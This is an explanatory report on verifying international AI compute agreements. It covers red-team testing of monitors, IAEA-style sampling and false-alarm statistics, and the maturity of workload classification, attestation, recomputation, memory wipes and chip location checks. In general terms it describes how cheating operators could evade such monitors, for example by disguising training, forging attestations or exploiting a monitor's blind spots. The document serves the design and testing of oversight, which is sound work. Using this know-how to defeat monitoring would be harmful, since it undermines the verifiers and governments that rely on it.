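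The five factors in the Common Criteria would make a decent template for reporting the testing team's effort: how long the team worked, how expert its members were, what they knew about the design, how much access they had to the equipment and what tools they used. The sponsor could also check the team's skill by planting a known weakness in some of the test units. If the team misses it, its failure to find other weaknesses is only weak evidence that there are none. Using several teams or repeating the trials would add confidence, by an amount that would have to be estimated statistically.

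Conclusions should also stay within the scope of the test. For example, the IAEA handbook describes an independent assessment of the equipment that protects the agency's data links. The assessors found that the equipment appeared to be properly configured at the sites they had evaluated, and the handbook doesn't extend the finding to other sites.

### Publishing the result without a guide to evasion

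The rule on publishing results must be set before testing begins. If each test of a mediocre system has an even chance of exposing a weakness, a builder that commissions four tests and publishes only the good news has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report. Registering each test in advance and publishing the outcome either way prevents this selective reporting. In Europe, the start-up Lucid Computing has said it will follow such a rule at its planned testbed, where the host institute will write the attack plan without showing it to the company.

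Testers can publish a result without publishing the method of attack. Daley suggests that some tests could be fully public, while a panel of people whom both sides trust, or who hold the right security clearances, would handle the sensitive ones. The panel would protect the methods and release the conclusions with their ranges of uncertainty. The Los Alamos figure of "79 out of 79", for example, is a clear warning to buyers but contains no instructions for an attack.

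An adequate public summary might read: "Six specialists with full design documents and four months of access produced a false report that the verifier accepted. The builder changed the design, and a second team of the same size could not get a false report accepted in four months." A legislator could compare this summary with the threat model, and it would give little help to someone trying to cheat.

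Cheats would learn from a published result, though, that an attack succeeded and roughly what resources it took, and so that it is worth trying. If the builder can repair the weakness, publication should wait until the repair is in place. The IAEA already does something similar with its own equipment. It may keep a report of a failing backup battery confidential until staff have serviced the device, because the report could help somebody time an attack. A flaw in a chip is harder to handle, since the repair may have to wait for the next generation of hardware. In that case the panel could announce at once that the method no longer meets its stated threat model and withhold the details. States that rely on the method need that warning, and a capable opponent might well find the flaw without help.

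Daley concedes that the parties will have no shared assurance if they distrust the panel's members, its handling of their secrets or its description of the results. Each side would probably insist that at least one of its own experts see the complete evidence, including the method of attack, and that expert's government would then know how to defeat the equipment. The panel would therefore have to assume that every party knew about a weakness from the day the panel examined it, and plan the repair accordingly.

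## How many tests are enough?

Even a monitor that no red team can defeat will make mistakes, and inspectors can't examine every chip on a list of 100,000. The verifier therefore has to decide how large a violation it must catch, how soon, with what probability, and how many false alarms it can tolerate. Nuclear inspectors have had numbers for all four since 1977, when an advisory group proposed them to the IAEA. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections rather than as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

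### The significant quantity

The number for size is the significant quantity, which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and it allows for material lost in manufacture.

The target for speed depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming that its factories are ready and it has tested everything else. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gave these figures:

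| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency could accept longer times in a state where it had found no sign of secret nuclear work, and it now sets targets state by state.

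Cochran thinks the numbers are too lax and estimates that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. He also finds the one-month goal puzzling, since it is longer than the conversion time. In 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a month is also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would have to report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council.

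The agency has not always met its own goals either. According to figures quoted by the think tank FDD (2017), in 2000 the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88 per cent of the 276 facilities holding material directly usable in weapons, and its timeliness goal at 85 per cent.

### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely check everything on a state's list. They check a random sample, and the IAEA's formula for its size is

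*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)), rounded up.

Here *N* is the number of declared items and *n* is the number to check. The verifier accepts a chance *β* of missing a violation (the non-detection probability), so the detection probability is 1 − *β*. The value *d* is the smallest number of false items that adds up to a violation. If each can on the list should hold 2 kg of plutonium, four empty cans mean that a significant quantity (8 kg) is missing, so *d* is 4.

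A random sample misses any given false item with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it missed each false item independently, it would miss all *d* with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, 100 of the entries are false, and the verifier wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Then *β* is 0.05, and 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 10,000 gives 295.1, so the inspectors need 296 checks. The number changes a great deal with the size of the violation:

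| False entries among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The size of the list matters much less if the share of false entries stays the same. With 1,000 false entries among 100,000, the inspectors need 300 checks. If Cochran is right that the quantity that matters is an eighth as large, they would need about 2,060 checks instead of 296.

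The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which take 23, 70 and 228 checks in the same example. Even a 20 per cent chance of detection may be enough to deter a state that expects many inspections and has a lot to lose.

The formula is an approximation, because inspectors don't check the same item twice. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it overestimates the number of checks needed by at most three in cases relevant to safeguards. (The exact answer for the example is 294.) Other shortcuts give too few. Darby found in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits For Reliability* that this was true of one of the two methods Sandia National Laboratories used to choose how many American nuclear weapons to test for reliability. The shortfall was important for a small stockpile but not for a large one. The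 first AI monitors may well number in the dozens, so their testers should use the exact calculation.

A larger error comes from assuming that the inspector recognises every false item picked. The formula's 95 per cent is the chance of picking at least one. If each check exposes a false item only half the time, the 296 checks give a 77 per cent chance of detection.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI training. About once every ten days, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for the fingerprints. The target is a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end.

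An owner of 100,000 chips who trained a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need only about ten modern chips for a year, and inspectors would have to examine some 24,300 chips a year to catch it. A run 400 times larger would need about 4,000 chips, and 60 inspections a year would do. Shavit estimates that an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor the world's training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. (An operation here is one arithmetic step on a chip.)

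However, a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the legal limit isn't evidence of a breach, because the owner could have stopped the run at that point. The guarantee and its sampling figures therefore apply only to runs of at least twice the limit.

### What a clean record proves

To find out how often a monitor misses violations, testers have to stage some and count the misses. Suppose the monitor catches every one. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

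After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as 10 per cent. After 60 trials the bound is 5 per cent, and after 300 it is 1 per cent. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 8 per cent after 60 trials. If each trial were a day-long training run on the same cluster, 300 trials would take most of a year.

Requiring zero misses also means that good monitors will often fail the test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, and one with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent still fails about a quarter of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a monitor must be much better than the standard the test is meant to prove.

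The trials also have to be independent. If 300 trials took place at three sites, and the result depended entirely on each site's wiring, the testers would have only three independent results, and the upper bound would be 63 per cent. A test report should therefore list the number of different sites, chip types and kinds of workload covered, as well as the number of trials.

### The false alarm problem

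Testers can bound the false alarm rate in the same way, by counting alarms at honest sites. For accounting checks, the IAEA generally sets this rate low, for example at 1 per cent. If the agency ran one such check a year at each of about 1,300 facilities, it would expect to investigate about 13 false alarms.

If a compute monitor checked 1,000 honest sites daily with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the verifier would get 1,000 × 365 × 0.01 = 3,650 false alarms a year. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* puts the IAEA's entire workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year. It also proposes that unusual compute readings should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, this would send inspectors to ten honest sites a day. The paper leaves calibrating the triggers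 for later work.

Real violations would be hard to find among so many alarms. If one site cheated for 30 days and the monitor detected it on 95 per cent of those days, there would be about 28 true alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and staff would soon learn to assume that each one was false.

What rate would be workable depends on how many alarms the staff can investigate properly:

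| False alarm rate per site per day | False alarms a year at 1,000 sites |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3,650 |
| 0.1% | 365 |
| 0.01% | about 37 |
| 0.001% | about 4 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the verifier would have about three false alarms a month, which a small team could manage. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a monitor's rate is that low takes about 30,000 honest site-days without a false alarm. That would take 300 days at 100 sites, or more than 80 years in a pilot at one data centre.

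Requiring a second, different test to confirm each alarm can cut false alarms. If two independent tests each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, both will raise a false alarm only 0.01 per cent of the time. But if planned maintenance produces odd power readings and odd network traffic on the same day, both tests will be wrong together.

The other way is to raise the threshold for an alarm, but the monitor then misses more cheating and takes longer to detect it. Suppose cheating shifts a site's daily reading by three standard deviations (a measure of ordinary random variation). At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the monitor catches the cheating on 75 per cent of days. At 0.01 per cent, it catches it on only 24 per cent of days. If the random variation is independent from day to day, the stricter setting still has an 85 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm over a week, and is almost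 certain to raise one over a month.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how quickly the verifier needs to know. Inspectors never settled this question in nuclear safeguards. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes wide disagreement about how timely safeguards need to be and whether effort should go into faster detection or greater sensitivity.

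### Why these numbers bound error and not evasion

All these calculations assume that violations are chosen at random. A monitor's 1 per cent miss rate applies only to the violations the testers tried. A cheat who works out which kind of workload the monitor misses will run only that kind, and the miss rate against that cheat will be 100 per cent. The bound from 300 clean trials does not cover this case, so red teams have to search for weaknesses directly.

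Sampling is more robust because an operator can't prepare for a random choice it doesn't know in advance. It still depends on the chips staying in place while inspectors count them. Baker sketches inspections in which staff watch the exits of rooms and buildings so that nobody can move chips out, and suggests a minimum holding period so that an operator can't claim to have just shipped the chips the inspectors asked to see.

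Baker and colleagues point out that a violator would exploit whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching false chip declarations and a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, the system has roughly a 30 per cent chance of catching a violator. Even that estimate can be too high, because several small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one.

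The nuclear record fits this reasoning. Baker found no sign that any state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, but several states built secret facilities. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four states, in three of them mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The sampling plans may have deterred diversion at declared sites, but they did not cover undeclared ones.

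### What would be a significant quantity of compute?

No equivalent number exists for AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development. Several authors have still had to pick a size to write a treaty or estimate a cost.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor training runs of 10²² operations or more, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips could do in about a week. It would also forbid further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations, since many of these models are openly available and can't be recalled. Baker and colleagues designed their system for much larger activities, involving thousands of chips over several months, partly because sampling may not distinguish small violations from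 statistical noise. To estimate the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that the violation to catch would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year.

The table converts these sizes into operations, assuming H100s running at the full speed Shavit uses, 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Published by | Size | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 16 chips for a week | 10²² |
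| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for several months | From about 10²⁵ |
| Baker | 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year | 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ |

The largest threshold is about 300,000 times the smallest. Part of the gap reflects different purposes, because a monitoring threshold should be lower than the violation a system must be sure to catch. Still, a verifier designed around Baker's figure would be almost useless for checking compliance with the draft treaty. Baker's range would already require examining 58,000 to 580,000 chips each year for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

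Experts dispute the significant quantity for plutonium, but it rests on physics that doesn't change. The danger of a training run, by contrast, depends on what the finished model can do, and Shavit notes that researchers can't yet predict this reliably from the amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart expect run size to become a poorer guide to danger, because better algorithms let smaller runs produce dangerous models and because much of the risk will come from further training and use of existing models. Any fixed number would therefore need to be revised regularly, and the parties would have to agree on who would do it.

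Less has been published on how soon the verifier should detect a violation. Shavit's 30 days start when training ends, and by then the owner has the model and can copy it. Inspectors may be able to recover diverted plutonium, but they could never be sure of finding every copy of a file. To catch a run before it finishes, Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sampling continuously. That could work for a run lasting several months, but monthly sampling would usually come too late for a run that 16 chips can finish in a week.

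A threshold also has to be larger than the measurement error. Cochran describes a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year. The fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, and the plant's accounts are typically uncertain by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium processed, so 4 to 8 kg could go missing unnoticed each year. A commercial plant ten times the size could lose a significant quantity in about a month. Compute accounting has the same weakness. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 3 per cent gap in the records amounts to nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations over 30 days, almost 800 times the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

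## What has been tested so far for AI hardware and workloads?

Few compute verification methods have produced enough results for calculations like these. As of December 2026, most public evidence consists of proposals and of laboratory results on equipment the developers controlled. Pilots have just begun, and adversarial tests by outsiders are even rarer.

Interest in AI verification has grown faster than the evidence that it works. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". A treaty that paused training now would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors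 and satellites until better tools let the data centres reopen. If that is right, approving a method too early would switch chips back on under a check that doesn't work, and a late approval would leave honest operators' chips idle.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

The broadest assessment is Ansari's, from April 2026. It covers writing on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and engineering research on hardware security, and merges overlapping proposals into twenty mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari graded each mechanism on its most advanced publicly documented version, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms have two grades because one variant is further along than another.

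| Grade | TRL | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, workload classification with a cooperative operator, coarse power monitoring, trade data analysis, physical inspection | Cloud access control, export controls, licensing based on companies' reports |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Workload classification against evasion, customer identity checks, location checks in software, chip registries, attestation on commercial hardware | Networking limits outside the chip, controls on chipmaking supplies |
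| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip metering, attestation of whole workloads, proof of training, guarantee processors, attestation that resists states | Off-switches, remote disablement, licences that the chip itself enforces |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Networking limits inside the chip |

Physical inspection is the only one of the six verification mechanisms in the top grade. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. These include on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations; proof of training, in which the developer saves records that let an inspector re-run parts of the process; and hardware that stops or slows a chip when its licence lapses.

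The mismatch is unsurprising because most of the deployable mechanisms reuse records that companies already keep for their own purposes, or depend on a government's authority over companies on its own territory. A rival state has no such authority and little reason to trust the records.

Ansari based the grades on published literature and didn't test any equipment. A mechanism can get the top grade even if no one has measured its error rates. For example, coarse power monitoring is graded as currently deployable, although Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. A literature review also can't include classified work, so intelligence agencies may know of better tools or of flaws in these.

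A 2025 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Barnett and colleagues reached conclusions similar to Ansari's. According to Ansari, they rated on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes existed. They gave high ratings to periodic data centre inspections, for which they saw no technological obstacle, and to monitoring the construction of new chip factories. The two assessments are not fully independent, because Ansari cites their judgement as part of the case for the low grade on metering.

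Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take about 4 more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that the opportunity to require such features may not last much longer than that, because governments can do so only while a few manufacturers make nearly all chips.

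Cankaya, at the same institute as Barnett, wants to avoid the wait by fitting monitors to existing chips. The working paper's design requirement is a system that could be deployed in weeks or months, using parts that suppliers can already provide in quantity. Nobody has yet shown that a system secure enough for rival states can meet that requirement.

### Recognising training from outside the chip

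Ansari reports that workload classification software trained on records such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The software used the cluster's power draw and network traffic, and the processor and memory activity of individual machines.

This result comes from a cooperative laboratory setting, and Ansari found no systematic test under deliberate evasion. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers, because each provider sees only part of the job.

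A single accuracy figure also combines missed training jobs with false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate. Software that correctly classified 95 per cent of each kind of job would find 95 of the training jobs but also flag 495 of the others, so about five in six alarms would be false.

Power readings for an entire site have a different weakness, which is that a single training run can be a tiny share of the total. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, or an average of 150 kW. That is 0.15 per cent of the power drawn by a 100-megawatt site, and ordinary variation could easily hide it. A site meter is therefore much better at revealing a large facility than a modest training run inside it.

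Measuring closer to the chip avoids much of this dilution. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current feeding a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. It used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current without touching the conductor. Software learned what idling and inference look like and flagged everything else. Because the software needs no examples of training, the method doesn't depend on guessing how a cheat would behave.

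Kimpson also tested five ways an operator might disguise training. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short recording segments that contained training, including the disguised ones. In a separate trial of continuous monitoring, the chip alternated between training and declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

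These results partly fill the gap that Ansari identified in April. If the 188 episodes were independent, catching all of them would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate for that kind of cheating at about 1.6 per cent, but they came from one experiment and so were probably not fully independent. The false alarm figure is less reassuring. One alarm in 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day, or some 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs with a monitor each. One alarm is far too little data to estimate the rate well, and a verifier might ignore an alarm that only one chip raised, so this experiment does not show how many false alarms a large site would produce.

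The monitor's weakest point is the recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip later sat idle. Staff would notice that failure at once. When the operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training later without raising an alarm during declared work. Reading the current may not require the operator's cooperation, but someone has to confirm what the chip was doing during the recording.

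The disguises make this a laboratory result with some adversarial testing. It isn't a red-team test, because the method's designer also chose the attacks.

### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Attestation technology is already on sale, but it is still immature for verifying AI compute. Commercial trusted execution environments isolate a cloud customer's code and data from other customers, the operating system and the hypervisor. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, verifies its firmware's signature before starting, and can issue signed reports on its own state.

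Commercial trusted execution environments generally aren't designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and they have a mixed record even against the attacks they are designed to stop. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found ways around SGX, an older Intel version of the technology. Public research since 2025 has shown that several commercial products can't keep their guarantees when the attacker has physical possession of the hardware.

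Ansari adds that, according to the April paper's sources, Nvidia's protection covered only work on a single GPU, whereas large training runs use thousands. The sources also said that Nvidia had suggested wider support in its next generation of chips. This part of the assessment could quickly go out of date, so a regulator should ask what the chips installed at a particular site can do.

Even an excellent product might not persuade a rival state. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, let alone their own. Location verification requires less of a chip and has advanced further commercially. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes an Nvidia tracking tool and includes an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

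Cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that uses zkSNARKs, a type of cryptographic proof. A company commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, so a customer can detect whether the company has secretly substituted a cheaper one. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

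FlashProve is a laboratory result that addresses only part of compute verification. A proof that a response came from the declared model is stronger evidence than a signed report from a chip whose owner may have tampered with it, but it doesn't cover other jobs the chips ran. Proving facts about training also takes much more computation. In 2023, zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient to use at the scale of training runs, so Shavit proposed checking those runs by re-running parts of the work on a cluster that both sides trusted. Cankaya treats such proofs as a backup to adopt if they mature.

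### Recomputation and network taps

The most ambitious design for recomputation is still a proposal. Cankaya presents it as a working draft that needs criticism "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory, and describes its threat model as under-developed. Cankaya also raises a problem that laboratories could start working on now. A mismatch between declared and recomputed work could come from a random hardware error, a software bug or cheating, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Detection deters much less if a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. Testing therefore has to find out which innocent faults are common, and the parties have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches that those faults don't explain.

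The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues designed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) are also a proposal. The taps would supply raw evidence of what a cluster did, but the paper leaves it to others to judge whether that work complied with the rules, and it does not cover hidden chips.

Amodo has gone furthest in turning these ideas into equipment. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for checking inference by re-running it, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Two honest runs of the same request can differ slightly because chips round their numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The checker has to allow for these differences without letting an operator swap in a different model undetected. Amodo has announced what the pilot contains but not how often it wrongly flags an honest operator or misses a substitution, and a regulator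 would need both figures.

Amodo's status report, the Verification SitRep, also grades the components of a recomputation system. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds that the algorithms have progressed significantly but that almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. It grades four components "not on track": the security of the servers that re-run the work, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

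These grades are fairly credible because a firm that builds such systems has little reason to exaggerate its own field's weaknesses. It has some incentive to do so, since unfinished work attracts funding and Lucid Computing cites the grades to explain why its testbed is needed. Still, the low grades went to the parts that matter most when the owner is hostile.

#### Proving that memory is empty

Some designs require the operator to wipe a cluster's memory from time to time and prove it, because the operator could otherwise keep a forbidden model there while the declared jobs run. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with such wipes, which are a supporting tool for verification. The operator fills the memory with data calculated from a random seed that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a short deadline for each answer. Correct answers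 within the deadline are evidence that the memory held the required data and so had no room for anything else.

The deadline matters because a cheater could keep only some of the data and calculate the rest on request. Amodo set the deadline at one millisecond. Its processor could do 40.9 million of the necessary calculations a second, or 40,900 before the deadline. Amodo arranged the data so that recreating any requested item would take at least 65,536 calculations, too many to finish in time.

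This protection makes filling the memory slow. A simple version would have needed more than 2,000 times as many items as the memory could hold and taken about 61 hours to fill 130 GiB. Splitting the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel was much faster. Amodo estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system, without the disks. Including the disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours, because a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill in the tests and a GB200 system can have 15 terabytes.

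Whether owners would accept the tool depends on how long each wipe takes. A monthly wipe takes up 3.3 per cent of a chip's time if it lasts 24 hours and 0.1 per cent if it lasts 43 minutes. Weekly wipes would take up about 14 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Putting disks elsewhere in the building could therefore save more time than any improvement in the calculation, and Amodo wants to study this.

Amodo extrapolated the 43-minute figure from timings on its own servers. The firm demonstrated the basic procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it wiped an attached drive and more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB memory. It expects to reduce the unwiped memory on a large system to less than 1 GiB, which could hold a model with about a billion one-byte weights but only a tiny fraction of a leading model. It had not yet worked out how long the questioning would take, or how to wipe the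 memory in network switches.

Nobody attacked the system in these tests, but an error in the published results shows why someone should. Amodo's original speed estimates were wrong because the analysis had left out part of a security requirement, and the firm, to its credit, published a correction. A builder has reason to want those estimates low, and an outsider can spot such a mistake more easily.

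#### Why inference comes first

Much of this work concerns inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in showing that monitored chips run only permitted models, as part of a coordinated pause in training. The alternative is to allow training and verify that it stays within agreed limits, which Lui considers technically harder. Lui doesn't want inference work to stop but warns against putting most of the field's effort into it.

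If Amodo's inference pilot succeeds, it will be evidence that inspectors can verify a treaty that halts training at declared sites. It will be much weaker evidence that they can verify a treaty that permits training runs below a certain size, because they would then have to measure each run to tell whether it was legal.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing is setting up the project closest to an adversarial test at a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The first version tests three kinds of claim, using verification equipment fitted to two servers with eight H100 chips each while the servers continue to do real work.

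| Claim | Main evidence | Published target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity anchored in the hardware | Detect an unauthorised change of location |
| How the operator uses them | A signed list of jobs, checked against power and network readings | Estimate compute from power to within 10 per cent; detect traffic above approved limits |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation from trusted execution environments | No separate figure |

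A further target covers the whole system: Lucid must fix every security flaw rated high or critical that the testing uncovers.

Lucid Computing builds and repairs the equipment, while the host institute plans the attacks without showing the company its plans. The results will be published whatever the outcome. The attacks will include attempts to forge attestations, falsify power readings and physically tamper with the hardware. The institute also runs the building, so its testers could have much the same access as a party under real inspection. However, Lucid chooses the claims and designs the defences, and the institute is a willing host.

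The targets are a good start, but they lack some of the numbers a verifier needs. They don't give a detection probability or false alarm rate for "detect", so one successful detection could arguably meet the target. The 10 per cent figure is more precise, and how much it matters depends on the kind of error. Random errors on separate servers would mostly cancel out across a large site, but an error that pushed every estimate the same way could hide the work of 10,000 chips at a site with 100,000. A violation of 10,000 chips is at the low end of the range Baker assumed when estimating the cost of inspections.

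At the other extreme, the draft treaty on superintelligence sets its monitoring threshold at about a week of computing on 16 H100s, the number in the testbed. Ten per cent of that number is less than two chips. Equipment accurate enough for one agreement could therefore be far too coarse for another.

Lucid Computing plans to move important components to "red teamed" within 18 months. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. If the 18 months began in the summer of 2026, the project would end around the start of 2028, although some findings could come out earlier under its publication rules. A system that survived red teaming would be ready to become a reference design for other engineers to scale up, and engineers would learn from any failure what to repair.

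Lucid Computing states that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It can't check undeclared chips, and it aims to measure and limit information leaks through side channels such as power use and timing, without promising to eliminate them. Scaling up is also unsolved. A site with 100,000 chips would need the equipment on 12,500 eight-chip servers instead of two. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices in the data path and confirming that each one is installed correctly. In its report, Amodo grades the similar task of confirming that network taps are installed correctly as "not on track".

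## What evidence have lawmakers asked for before requiring chip location checks?

Lucid Computing's testbed has not yet produced a result on chip location, but the US Congress may soon make location checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act would require a way to show that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in a forbidden country, chiefly China. Its sponsors wrote it before anyone had published field results for the most ambitious method it covers.

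Lawmakers are in a hurry because of smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but that count is only a minimum because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

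### How a reply time limits distance

In that method, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, a trusted server called a landmark times how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the method gives a maximum distance but not a minimum.

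Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks chips sold to a data centre 300 km away in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even at the full speed of light. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the data centre in Malaysia could reply in about 3 milliseconds over a direct cable. That leaves 10 milliseconds for detours and slow equipment. A genuine reply in under 13 milliseconds rules out China.

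Near a border, there is almost no margin for delay. If a data centre is 150 km from China, even a landmark right beside it has to receive the reply within one millisecond, and ordinary delays in the network or the chip could use that up. A late reply means only that the landmark can't rule out that the chip is in China. Adding landmarks narrows the gaps between them. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique of the bill, cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need between 39 and 500 landmarks.

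Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems check that their neighbours are still there. A smuggler would then have to move the whole group, though the check doesn't show where the group is.

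In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key that signs its replies, so the landmark might be timing a different machine. They propose identifying each chip by features of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests, which is encouraging for a first attempt, but tests that small can't rule out a fairly high error rate.

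### What the published studies support

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made an early case for the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS estimated that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It judged delay-based checks to be much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

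The fullest public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

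The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what ping checks and physical inspection would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. That ranking is more reliable than any single cost figure because it held in every scenario. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how often a ping check catches a diverted chip, and there is no public field data on that rate.

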